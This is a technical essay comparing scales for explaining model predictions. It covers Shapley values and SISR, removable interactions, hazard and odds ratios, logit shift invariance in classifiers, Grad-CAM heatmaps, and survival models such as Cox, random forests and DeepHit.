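*Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) argues against reporting interactions at all in many cases. Interaction values have several competing definitions, all of which take a lot of computation, and long lists of them can overwhelm users. The paper also argues that many apparent interactions come from how an analyst measures a model's output or performance, and that a suitable transformation would remove them. Its proposed method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), learns the transformation together with the attributions.

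SISR builds on the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. They minimise

Σ w(D) [v(D) − v(∅) − Σ φj]²,

where the outer sum runs over sets of features D, the inner sum runs over the features in D, and the weights are those that SurvSHAP(t) uses. The fit must be exact for the full set. In the running example, this forces the Shapley values for the hazard to add up to 3. They then overstate the effect of knowing only A (1.25 instead of 1) and of knowing only B (1.75 instead of 1.5). Both errors equal half the interaction.

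SISR replaces v(D) − v(∅) with T(v(D) − v(∅)), where T can be any increasing function with T(0) = 0. It then chooses T and the attributions, now written γj, to minimize the weighted errors. The squared attributions must sum to 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect fit. The user can also limit the number of features with non-zero attributions, hence "sparse" in the name.

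She gives T(v) = log(1 + v) as an example of a transformation that turns products into sums. It suits the running example if we measure hazards relative to the average of 3. Knowing A multiplies the expected hazard by 4/3, knowing B multiplies it by 3/2, and knowing both multiplies it by 2. The logarithms are 0.288, 0.405 and 0.693. The first two add up to the third, so no interaction remains.

These numbers still differ from the log-hazard attributions of 0.35 and 0.55, because those attributions average the logarithms of people's hazards, whereas SISR averages the hazards before transforming them. The order matters even more for survival. The function log(−log S) makes a Cox model's individual predictions additive, but not its average survival probabilities. At a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.1, knowing A raises the transformed average by 0.294 and knowing B raises it by 0.438, but knowing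 both raises it by 0.750, not by their sum of 0.732. A learned scale may therefore differ from the one on which the model is additive.

The hazard is only an illustration here, because SISR is designed for global importance, where v(D) measures how well a model performs with the features in D. Applying it to single predictions would produce a different transformation for each patient and time, so the attributions would no longer be comparable.

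### The alternating algorithm

The algorithm alternates between the transformation and the attributions:

1. Hold the attributions fixed and fit T. Arrange the sets in order of v(D), and use the sum of the attributions in each set as a first guess for T. Wherever the guesses fall, replace the neighbouring values with their weighted average, until the sequence never decreases.
2. Hold T fixed and improve the attributions. Adjust them in the direction that reduces the error fastest, keep the largest ones up to the user's limit, set the rest to zero, and rescale. Repeat until they settle.
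3. Return to step 1 until neither part changes.

She proves that updating the attributions never increases the error, whatever the starting point. The algorithm can still stop at a local minimum that isn't the best solution overall.

Because T can be any increasing function, the best fit depends only on the order of the values v(D), not on their sizes. For a model of house prices in Boston, She measured performance first by the mean squared error and then by a decreasing exponential function of it. Under the conventional Shapley values, distance to employment centres went from a minor feature to the leading one, and the attributions of several other features became negative. The SISR attributions stayed almost the same. This stability follows from the method's design, because both measures rank the sets of features in the same order, although She presents it as evidence of robustness.

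However, the order may not contain enough information to determine the attributions. In the running example, the expected hazard is lowest when neither feature is known, higher when only A is known, higher still when only B is known, and highest when both are known. Any two positive attributions fit this order as long as B's is larger. Attributions of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B fit as well as 0.1 and 0.995, so the relative importance of the two features would depend on where the algorithm started. With ten features, there are 1,023 non-empty sets to order, which narrows the range of solutions considerably.

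### Simulations and the prostate data

She used simulations with ten features to test whether SISR could recover six known transformations: a square root, a fifth root, an exponential, a logarithm, a tangent and a normal distribution function. The estimated curve closely followed the true one in every case. However, the conditions were favourable. Each feature counted twice as much as the one before, so no two sets of features had the same total, and the simulated noise never changed the order of the sets.

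Another simulation used a cube root as the true transformation, three equally important features among 10 to 25, and noise that could change the order. With 25 features and moderate noise, SISR found all three important features in every one of 100 runs but estimated their sizes poorly. Its agreement with the true attributions averaged 0.655, where 1 is perfect, and crediting only one of the three would have scored 0.577. At the highest noise level, SISR found 81% of the important features when there were 10 features in total and 62% when there were 25.

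In the main medical example, a linear regression predicts the volume of a prostate tumour from eight clinical measurements. The regression is refitted for every set of predictors D, and v(D) is the resulting R², the share of variation explained. Conventional Shapley values and SISR both ranked the spread of cancer through the prostate's capsule and the level of prostate-specific antigen as the two most important predictors. Conventional Shapley values put invasion of the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate, third, with more than 10% of the total importance, while SISR gave it almost none.

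She considers the SISR result correct because other statistical methods agree with it. Two versions of stepwise selection drop seminal vesicle invasion, the lasso (which adds predictors gradually) adds it last, and its p-value in the full regression is about 0.6. But these methods measure what a predictor adds once the others are in the model, whereas a Shapley value also counts what it explains without them. If two identical predictors each explained 60% of the variation, a selection method would drop one, while each would have a Shapley value of 30%. Both answers are defensible, so agreement with variable selection does not prove that an attribution is correct. She also cites two urology papers, but they concern the prognosis of patients with seminal vesicle invasion, whereas the regression predicts tumour volume.

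### Using a learned scale and interactions together

A monotone transformation cannot remove every interaction. For example, it cannot remove the interaction between sex and a treatment that doubles the hazard in women and halves it in men. SISR would still produce one number per feature for such a model, and the analyst could tell that the numbers fit badly only from the remaining error.

She therefore proposes an extension that learns a transformation and adds interaction terms on the transformed scale. It would need a rule for choosing between a transformation and an interaction, because either can explain the same data. In the running example, adding an interaction of 0.5 on the original hazard scale fits perfectly, and so does taking logarithms with no interaction. She suggests limiting the number of non-zero terms. This would favour the logarithm here because it gives a shorter explanation,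 whether or not the model had added its effects on the log-hazard scale.

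## Is an interaction created by the transformation real?

A logarithm or an interaction term can describe the same predictions equally well, so we can't tell from the predictions alone whether an induced interaction is an artefact or a fact about risk. Langbein and colleagues call such interactions artefacts of the transformation, while advocates of explaining survival probabilities treat them as part of what happens to patients. Statisticians and epidemiologists had this argument long before SHAP existed, about what they call effect modification, where a treatment's effect differs between groups. The effect can differ between two groups on one scale and be the same on another.

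### Equal differences and unequal ratios

Bulbulia (2024) gives a simple example in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*. Two groups have average outcomes of 5 and 15 without a treatment, and 10 and 20 with it. The treatment adds 5 in both groups, so there is no effect modification on the difference scale. But it doubles the outcome in the first group and raises it by only a third in the second, so there is effect modification on the ratio scale.

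Any two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on at least one of these scales, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) state in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. To prove it, write p00 for the outcome with neither factor, p10 with only the first, p01 with only the second and p11 with both, all above zero. If there is no interaction in differences, p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. If there is none in ratios, p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

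(p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) = 0.

One factor therefore has no effect when the other is absent. By the first equation, it also has no effect when the other is present, so only one factor affects the outcome.

Two factors can also interact on both scales, as they would in Bulbulia's example if the second group's outcome with treatment were 25. In a Cox model, the result means that features with no interaction on the log-hazard must interact on the hazard. The result does not extend to the survival probability. In the running example, where A doubles the hazard and B triples it, the features interact on neither the log-hazard nor the survival probability at one moment in time.

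### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem for research on memory. In an imaginary experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The researcher wants to know about the information stored in memory but measures the share of correct answers, which is some increasing function of that information. The share falls further in the second condition, but this doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there. Loftus draws four possible functions. With two of them, information also declines faster in the second condition. With another it declines equally in both, and with the last it declines faster in the first.

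An interaction is removable if a monotone transformation of the outcome can make the effects additive. No such transformation can remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction between groups, because an increasing function never changes which of two outcomes is larger. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) give an example in *Interpretation of Interaction*. Women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of cancer of the womb lining compared with those who had not, but obese women who had used it had 0.67 times the risk of obese women who had not.

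The interactions that the transformation induces in a Cox model are removable, since the analyst can undo the transformation. In a Cox model that is additive on the log-hazard, the same change in one feature, with the others fixed, cannot raise one patient's predicted survival at a given time and lower another's. A model that shows this pattern must therefore contain an interaction. This test applies to the predictions and not to Shapley values, which can differ in sign between patients even in an additive Cox model.

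The test can fail if effects on the hazard change over time. In one example, the baseline hazard is 0.1 a year. One feature doubles the hazard in year one and halves it in year two, and a second feature quadruples it in year two only. Their effects are additive on the log-hazard at every moment. Yet the first feature lowers two-year survival from 81.9% to 77.9% in people without the second feature and raises it from 60.7% to 67.0% in people with it. This reversal is possible because survival depends on the whole history of the hazard, so it is not a function of the log-hazard at any one time.

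An interaction without a reversal can also be impossible to remove if both factors have at least three levels. Loftus gives this example of response probabilities:

| | Level a | Level b | Level c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Level q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Level r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every row increases from left to right and every column from top to bottom. If some scale made the effects additive, each cell would be a row value plus a column value. Since 0.70 is more than 0.65, r + b would exceed q + c. Since 0.45 is more than 0.35, q + a would exceed p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c, but the table has 0.50 for the first combination and 0.55 for the second, so no scale can remove the interaction.

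Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, examined 66 statistically significant interactions in one year's issues of a journal on ageing and classified only four as non-removable. Berrington de González and Cox warn against dismissing all removable interactions, because some matter in practice. They also warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret, such as the cube root of an outcome that is not a volume.

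An interaction that a transformation can remove may still be real in the underlying process. Birnbaum (1974) studied ratings of people described by two adjectives and found interactions that rescaling the ratings could have removed. In a further experiment, participants judged how much two such people differed in likeableness. The order of their answers was inconsistent with additive models. Birnbaum took this as confirmation that the interactions were real.

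### Absolute risk and prevention

Bulbulia recommends the additive scale for most policy questions because differences in outcomes are often easier to act on. Berrington de González and Cox illustrate this with a lung cancer study of whether people exposed to asbestos need special help to stop smoking. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had been exposed, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people with both 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate effects would give 221, and adding the extra risks would give 30.9. The observed 43.1 was significantly below 221 but not significantly above 30.9.

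Berrington de González and Cox conclude that a special programme is unnecessary because smoking adds about the same absolute risk for people with and without asbestos exposure. The estimates are less reassuring, since smoking adds 32.9 times the baseline risk for people with exposure and 20.7 times for people without it. The study could not distinguish this gap from chance, but it did not show that the gap is zero.

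For two harmful factors, an interaction in absolute risk also gives information about individuals if there is no confounding and neither factor ever protects anyone. The interaction contrast for the risk of death by a given date is then the share of people who would die by that date only if they had both factors, minus the share for whom either factor alone would be enough. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* explains this for treatments, and the same reasoning works for harmful factors.

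In the running example with a constant baseline hazard of 0.05 a year, the contrast for survival after two years is −0.106, so the contrast for the risk of death is +0.106. If A and B were causes that met these assumptions, at least 10.6% of people would die within two years with both factors but not with either one alone. After 20 years, the contrast for risk is −0.185, so either factor alone would be enough to cause death within that time for at least 18.5% of people. The transformation creates both interactions, but they imply facts about how many people would die.

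However, these facts do not require A and B to affect each other in the body. If the baseline hazard is constant, halving everyone's lifetime doubles the hazard, and cutting it to a third triples it. One person might live for 12 years with neither factor, six with only A, four with only B and two with both. A halves this person's lifetime whether or not they have B. But if we count deaths at three years, the person has died only if they had both factors, and if we count at eight years, either factor is enough. The apparent change from reinforcement to redundancy comes from when we count.

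### Do ratios carry over better between populations?

The usual argument for ratios is that they carry over better to populations with different baseline risks. Suppose a treatment lowers risk by five percentage points in a trial where 20% of untreated patients have the event. The same reduction is impossible in a population with an untreated risk of 3%, because the treated risk would be −2%. A hazard ratio always gives a possible risk. In *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025) point out that models of risk differences need "purely mathematical" interactions to avoid impossible predictions. The additive risk scale can therefore create interactions too.

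This argument shows that a constant ratio is possible, not that ratios stay constant. Girerd, Rabilloud and colleagues (2016), in *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale*, give a reason to doubt that they do in heart surgery. An operation can prevent only some kinds of death, and older patients die more often from other causes. An operation that prevents five deaths per 1,000 patients a year might reduce the death rate from 10 to 5 in younger patients, a ratio of 0.5, and from 50 to 45 in older ones, a ratio of 0.9.

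An additive hazards model suits this situation:

h(t|x) = h0(t) + b1x1 + … + bpxp.

Each coefficient is now a difference in the hazard, such as extra deaths per 1,000 patients a year. In the more general Aalen model, the coefficients can change with time.

### One operation and two conclusions about age

Girerd and colleagues fitted a Cox model and an additive hazards model to data on 9,862 patients who had coronary bypass surgery in Quebec. They compared operations using both internal thoracic arteries with operations using one. The 1,070 patients whose surgeons used both arteries were younger and healthier on average, so the researchers adjusted for each patient's estimated probability of receiving that operation.

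| | Cox model, hazard ratio (95% interval) | Additive model, deaths per 1,000 patient-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of using both arteries at age 60 | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.91) | −3.60 (−7.07 to −0.13) |
| Change in this effect per year of age | × 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) | +0.10 (−0.27 to +0.46) |

The p-value for the change with age was 0.05 in the Cox model and 0.61 in the additive model. Girerd and colleagues conclude that the relative benefit falls with age while the absolute benefit stays similar. They warn that a doctor who saw only the Cox results would be less likely to offer older patients the operation. Their Cox models for separate age groups imply that surgeons would have to use both arteries in 20 patients aged 60 or under, or 22 patients over 70, for one more patient to be alive after ten years.

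The evidence for a similar absolute benefit is weak. For patients between 60 and 70, the number needed to treat was 36. The additive model's estimate also points in the same direction as the Cox model's, with the benefit shrinking from 4.6 deaths per 1,000 patient-years at age 50 to 2.6 at age 70. Its interval is wide and includes both a benefit that grows considerably with age and one that disappears by 70. The conflict is clearer in the unadjusted results, where the hazard ratio moved towards 1 by a factor of 1.04 per year of age, while the absolute benefit grew by 0.34 deaths per 1,000 patient-years. Confounding makes these figures a poor guide to treatment, but both models describe the same patients.

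### Averaging changes a hazard ratio

A hazard ratio that is constant for people with the same covariates (other features) may not be constant for the whole population. Phillippo and colleagues distinguish conditional effects, which hold the covariates fixed, from marginal effects, which compare averages over the population. Hazard ratios and odds ratios are non-collapsible, which means that even without confounding, the marginal ratio is not generally a weighted average of the conditional ones.

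In the running example, half the population has B, independently of A. The table shows A's hazard ratio when the analyst ignores B.

| | Start | 2 years | 13 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio of A with B held fixed | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Hazard ratio of A, ignoring B | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| Share with B among survivors without A | 50% | 45% | 21% | 2% |
| Share with B among survivors with A | 50% | 40% | 7% | 0% |

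People with both features die fastest, so B soon becomes rarer among survivors with A than among survivors without A. This lowers the average hazard of the group with A and brings the ratio closer to 1. After many years, hardly anyone with B is left in either group, and the ratio returns towards 2.

This weakens one argument for explaining the log-hazard, that a feature's attribution there does not depend on the other features. The attribution does depend on which other features the model includes, though not on the patient's values for them. A would have a smaller effect in a Cox model trained without B, even though the two features are independent. Including B would not change the average difference that A makes to survival probability at a given time, because risk differences are collapsible.

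Hazard differences are also collapsible if the hazards are additive and the features are independent. Adding hazards multiplies survival probabilities, so A reduces survival by the same proportion in people with and without B. The share of survivors who have B is then the same with and without A, and the hazard difference stays constant.

### How averages can lead to conflicting treatment decisions

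Phillippo and colleagues prove that conditional and marginal averages can rank treatments differently only if the best treatment varies between patients. A preprint of their review, *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024), gives an example with three treatments and a covariate spread evenly between −1 and 1. Compared with treatment A, treatment B lowers the log-odds of a harmful event by 4 on average and treatment C by 3. B is also better than C for 75% of patients, but the average risk is lower with C (7.7%) than with B (8.7%).

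The conflict arises because the logistic function is curved. For patients with a covariate value of 1, B lowers the log-odds by three more than C, but their risk is already only 0.67% with C and falls to 0.03% with B. For patients with a value of −1, C lowers the log-odds by only one more than B, but their risk is 27% with C and 50% with B. B has the better average log-odds effect mainly because of reductions that prevent very few events.

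In a second example from the preprint, a quarter of the patients have a biomarker. The table gives the number of harmful events among 1,000 patients on each treatment and the odds ratios compared with A.

| Treatment | Events, 750 without biomarker | Events, 250 with biomarker | Total events | Marginal odds ratio | Average conditional odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 202 | 156 | 358 | – | – |
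| B | 89 | 42 | 131 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| C | 13 | 144 | 157 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| D | 137 | 6 | 143 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

B has the best marginal odds ratio and the fewest events, while C has the best average conditional odds ratio. But B is not the best choice for any patient, and giving C to patients without the biomarker and D to patients with it would leave only 19 events. Phillippo and colleagues recommend calculating both averages and, if the rankings conflict, considering separate decisions for subgroups. With survival data, the ranking by marginal hazard ratio can also change over time.

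### What an induced interaction is evidence of

Whether an induced interaction is an artefact therefore depends on what someone infers from it. In the running example, A lowers two-year survival by 8.6 percentage points in people without B and by 19.2 points in people with B. This is true of the model's output and, if the model is accurate, of patients too. A doctor who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible in the next two years should use this difference.

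The model has not learned a special effect of having A and B together, since its formula contains no such term. The interaction alone is also not enough to infer a biological mechanism, nor is the lack of an interaction on the log-hazard enough to infer separate mechanisms, because Berrington de González and Cox's warning that statistical interaction need not be biological applies to every scale.

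Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same distinction in psychology. They accept a finding that older people's memory test scores fall more over a week than younger people's, but not the inference that the underlying process of forgetting differs in the same way. They also doubt that there is a single correct scale for that process. Even if response times come from a gradual build-up of evidence in the brain, the speed of that build-up may be a nonlinear function of how fast neurons fire, so effects that are additive on one scale may interact on the other.

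## Does the scale before the transformation have a definite meaning?

Calling an induced interaction an artefact assumes that the model has an earlier scale without that interaction. For a yes-or-no outcome, this scale is easy to find because we can calculate the log-odds from the probability. But a classifier with three or more classes computes one logit per class, and its probabilities do not determine those logits.

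### Three logits

The softmax gives class c the probability exp(zc)/Σ exp(zk), where zk is the logit of class k. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(t), which cancels. The amount can depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for all classes.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and horses using two independent yes/no features, slit pupils (x1) and a collar (x2), each present in half of the animals. The logits are 2x1 for cat, x2 for dog and 0 for horse. A second model adds 3x2 to all three logits. For an animal with both features, the logits are 2, 1 and 0 in the first model and 5, 4 and 3 in the second. Both models give probabilities of 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for horse, and their probabilities also match for every other animal.

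| Quantity explained | Attribution of slit pupils | Attribution of collar |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit, first model | 1 | 0 |
| Cat logit, second model | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit, either model | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat logit minus horse logit, either model | 1 | 0 |
| Cat probability, either model | 0.227 | −0.061 |

For the cat logit, the collar is irrelevant in one model and the most important feature in the other. Adding a different multiple of x2 could give the collar any attribution.

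The difference between two logits does not depend on t, because t cancels: (zc + t) − (zk + t) = zc − zk. This difference equals log(pc/pk), so the predictions determine it. The logit difference that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for language models is therefore well defined. However, the attribution depends on which class the analyst chooses for comparison. The collar counts against cat when the alternative is dog but makes no difference when the alternative is horse.

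Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call individual logits "meaningless on their own" for this reason. To account for why explanations of logits often look sensible anyway, they treat exp(zc) as proportional to the joint probability density of the image and the class. On this reading, adding t changes how typical an image is but not its class probabilities. When they trained networks so that this implied density matched real images better, the gradients of the logits became more informative, and when the match was worse, the gradients became less informative. A single logit then has a meaning, but it concerns how typical the image is as well as its class, and standard training does not require the implied density to be accurate.

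### An altered image classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that matter for a class. A late layer of the network contains many coarse maps of the picture, each showing where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the chosen output with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and removes the negative regions.

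Lerma and Lucas summed the activations in the top-left cell of every map in the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In a photograph of a soccer ball, the heatmap for the ball's logit moved from the ball to the top-left corner. The heatmap for the "maze" logit also highlighted the corner. The probability heatmaps did not change. Lerma and Lucas show only a few photographs, but the probability heatmaps would stay the same for any photograph, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

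Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large shift. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the derivatives sum to zero over the classes. If the last layer is linear, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' weights in that layer at its small random starting value. Other training methods can behave differently, and anyone can introduce the shift by editing a finished network.

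In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas consider whether a classifier's intended output is the logits, with the probabilities as a convenient way to display them, or the probabilities, with the logits as an intermediate step. They favour the second view because training compares the probabilities with the correct answers. This is a good reason to reject single logits but not logit differences, because those depend only on the probabilities.

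### Choosing one set of logits

Another response is to agree on one of the many equivalent sets of logits. Shrikumar and colleagues do this in their proposed correction to DeepLIFT by subtracting the average over classes. In the example with three animals, the centred cat logit is (4x1 − x2)/3 in both models, so both give attributions of 0.67 for slit pupils and −0.17 for the collar.

In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) studied models in which each class's logit is a sum of one curve per feature. They drew six sets of curves for the same three-class problem, including one in which all the curves rise and one in which they all fall. All six sets give the same predictions. As the feature increases, one class becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

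Their remedy is to choose the smoothest set of curves, on the condition that each curve rises or falls with the average log-probability of its class. Without this condition, the smoothest set would be the centred logits. The method therefore needs the probabilities, averaged over a population, to choose between equivalent logits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on data about all live births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: alive, ten causes of death and all other causes. The usual plots show logits relative to "alive", which do not change when every class's logit shifts by the same amount. In these plots, the risk of every cause of death falls as birthweight rises to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found them misleading and asked why the causes did not differ more. After the correction, the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in an accident than heavier babies.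 Both plots can be right, because the smallest babies' chance of survival is lower by a larger factor than their chance of a fatal accident. A difference between logits has a definite meaning, but it compares one class with another and need not move in the same direction as the class's probability.

### What a heatmap for a probability contains

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, found an exact relation between Grad-CAM heatmaps on the two scales. It follows from the gradient of the softmax. Raising a class's own logit changes its probability at the rate pc(1 − pc), and raising the logit of another class k changes it at the rate −pc pk. If A is any activation in the late layer, the chain rule gives

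∂pc/∂A = pc(1 − pc) ∂zc/∂A − Σ pc pk ∂zk/∂A,

where the sum runs over all classes except c. Since 1 − pc is the sum of the other classes' probabilities, this becomes

∂pc/∂A = pc Σ pk (∂zc/∂A − ∂zk/∂A).

Grad-CAM only averages these gradients and multiplies them by activations, so the heatmaps combine in the same way. Before the removal of negative regions, the heatmap for the probability of class c is

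pc Σ pk (Ec − Ek),

where Ek is the heatmap for the logit of class k. (Some intermediate lines of Cai's proof have the sign reversed, but the final formula is correct.) With the probabilities from the animal example, the difference between cat and dog gets a weight of 0.665 × 0.245 = 0.163 and the difference between cat and horse gets 0.060.

This result supports using probabilities, because anything that raises all logits equally cancels, including Lerma and Lucas's corner. Using probabilities also removes regions that belong to other classes from the heatmap. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Cai's heatmap for the cat's logit also highlighted the dog, but the heatmap for the cat's probability did not. This may help explain why methods of this kind tended to do better with probabilities in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

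But the formula also shows that a probability heatmap is a sum of logit differences, weighted by the probabilities. Advocates of logits can accept the formula and still object to the weights, whose total, pc(1 − pc), approaches zero as pc approaches 1. For a picture of an axolotl, a network gave the correct class a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal. The failure probably comes from rounding, because standard 32-bit arithmetic stores such a probability as exactly 1. A small common factor alone should not cause it, since the software rescales each heatmap for display.

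Cai explains the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This prevents the heatmap from vanishing, but the extra logit means that common shifts affect it again. Dividing the probability heatmap by pc(1 − pc) instead gives the heatmap for log(pc/(1 − pc)), the log-odds of class c against all the others together. The weights on the other classes then add up to 1, so common shifts still cancel. But these log-odds are generally not additive in the features, because they equal zc minus the logarithm of a sum over the other classes.

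With only two classes, the probability heatmap is a multiple of the logit-difference heatmap, so the two look the same. The choice of scale is still open for Shapley values, because they compare many inputs with different probabilities and therefore different weights.

### The log-hazard in a Cox model

The Cox model also has two parts that can trade off against each other, the baseline hazard and the score. Suppose that two versions of a model give the same hazards:

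log h0(t) + G(t|x) = log h0*(t) + G*(t|x).

Then G* − G = log h0 − log h0*, which depends only on time, so at any given time the two scores differ by the same amount for everyone. This difference changes the score's base value but not the attributions. In an ordinary Cox model, the score does not change with time, so the difference must be constant. For example, doubling the baseline hazard and subtracting log 2 ≈ 0.693 from everyone's score leaves each person's hazard and attributions unchanged.

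The log-hazard is not arbitrary, because anyone who has the survival curve can calculate it. In this respect it resembles the difference between two logits. If a Cox model has at least two continuous features that affect the hazard, the log-hazard is also the only smooth transformation of the hazard on which their effects add, apart from changes of unit and zero point. This is because effects add only if the cross-derivative is zero, which requires the transformation to be a straight-line function of the log-hazard. If all the features are yes/no, effects can also add on other scales, as they do for the survival probability at one moment in the running example.

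Any positive hazard can be written in the multiplicative form that Langbein and colleagues assume, so one can always calculate a score G. In a Cox model G is a sum of single-feature effects, but in other models it need not be. Being able to calculate G therefore does not establish that the effects in every survival model add up on the log-hazard scale.

### Forests and neural networks

In *Random Survival Forests*, Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2008) build each tree from a random resample of the patients. Each split uses whichever of a random selection of features best separates patients by survival. In each final group, the cumulative hazard is the sum, over event times so far, of deaths divided by patients still at risk. The forest averages these cumulative hazards over its trees, so its output is additive across trees but not necessarily across features.

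The log scale has no special status here, as a forest of two trees shows. One tree uses only feature A and predicts a cumulative hazard of 0.2 without it and 0.6 with it. The other uses only feature B and predicts 0.2 without it and 0.8 with it. The forest averages the two trees, so it predicts 0.2 with neither feature, 0.4 with only A, 0.5 with only B and 0.7 with both. The interaction contrast is zero for the cumulative hazard but −0.36 for its logarithm. Real forests use many features in each tree, so their effects generally do not add on either scale.

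Ishwaran and colleagues also define a single risk score, ensemble mortality. It adds up a patient's cumulative hazard over the follow-up times of everyone in the data, and estimates how many deaths there would have been if everyone had resembled that patient. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) describes a similar score in current software. Because Shapley values are linear, attributions for such a score are sums of the attributions for the cumulative hazard at each time. They are well defined but depend on which times are chosen.

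DeepHit divides time into periods and applies a softmax to one logit per period, which gives the probability that the event happens in each. *CenTime* (2023) points out that this treats different times of death as separate classes. The logit for a single period therefore has the same problem as the cat logit. The hazard in period l does not, since, as Chen shows, it is the probability of the event in that period divided by the total probability for that period and all later ones. Its logarithm is

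log hl = zl − log Σ exp(zm), with m running from l to the last period.

The logarithm of the sum can create interactions even if every logit is additive. Suppose there are three periods, and all the logits are zero for a patient with neither of two features. One feature triples exp(z2) and the other triples exp(z3). The hazard in the first period is then 1/3 with neither feature, 1/5 with either one and 1/7 with both, which gives an interaction contrast of 0.17 on the log-hazard. A real DeepHit network can also have interactions in the logits.

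Nnet-survival, another network that Chen describes, computes the log-odds of the hazard in each period. The log-odds are close to the log-hazard when the hazard is small (−4.60 versus −4.61 for a hazard of 1%), but not when it is large (−0.85 versus −1.20 for 30%). The scale also depends on the length of the periods, because effects that are additive in the log-odds of a monthly hazard are generally not exactly additive in the log-odds of a yearly one.

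### Models that add on log time

In an accelerated failure time model, features stretch or compress the survival curve along the time axis. If A halves every survival time and B cuts it to a third, as in the earlier example, their effects of −0.69 and −1.10 add on the log of the survival time. An analyst could explain the log of the predicted median survival time and find no interaction between A and B.

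Whether these effects also add on the log-hazard scale depends on the shape of the survival curve. Suppose the baseline survival probability is 1/(1 + t). At t = 1, the hazard is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.67 with only A, 0.75 with only B and 0.86 with both. A therefore multiplies the hazard by 1.33 in patients without B and by 1.14 in patients with B, although it halves survival time in both groups. At time zero, A doubles the hazard in both groups. An explanation of this model on the log-hazard scale would therefore include an interaction and a time-dependent effect, neither of which exists on the log-time scale.

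The exception is the Weibull model, whose baseline hazard is proportional to a power of time, t^(k−1). Chen notes that it is both a proportional hazards model and an accelerated failure time model. Halving survival times multiplies the hazard by 2^k, so the log-hazard attributions are −k times the log-time attributions, and both scales rank the features in the same order by absolute size.

### Which models have a privileged scale?

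| Model | Scale on which the features' effects add |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Log-odds |
| Additive softmax model, three or more classes | Difference between any two logits |
| Cox model | Log-hazard |
| Additive hazards model | Hazard |
| Accelerated failure time model | Log survival time |
| Random survival forest | None in general |
| DeepHit | None in general |

The case for privileging one scale is therefore strongest for the first five models, whose formulas specify the scale on which effects add. That scale is the log-hazard only for the Cox model and its special cases. Boosted trees and neural networks trained with the Cox loss are harder to classify, because their features can interact on both the log-hazard and hazard scales. An analyst can measure the share of variation in a fitted model's predictions that comes from interactions on each scale.
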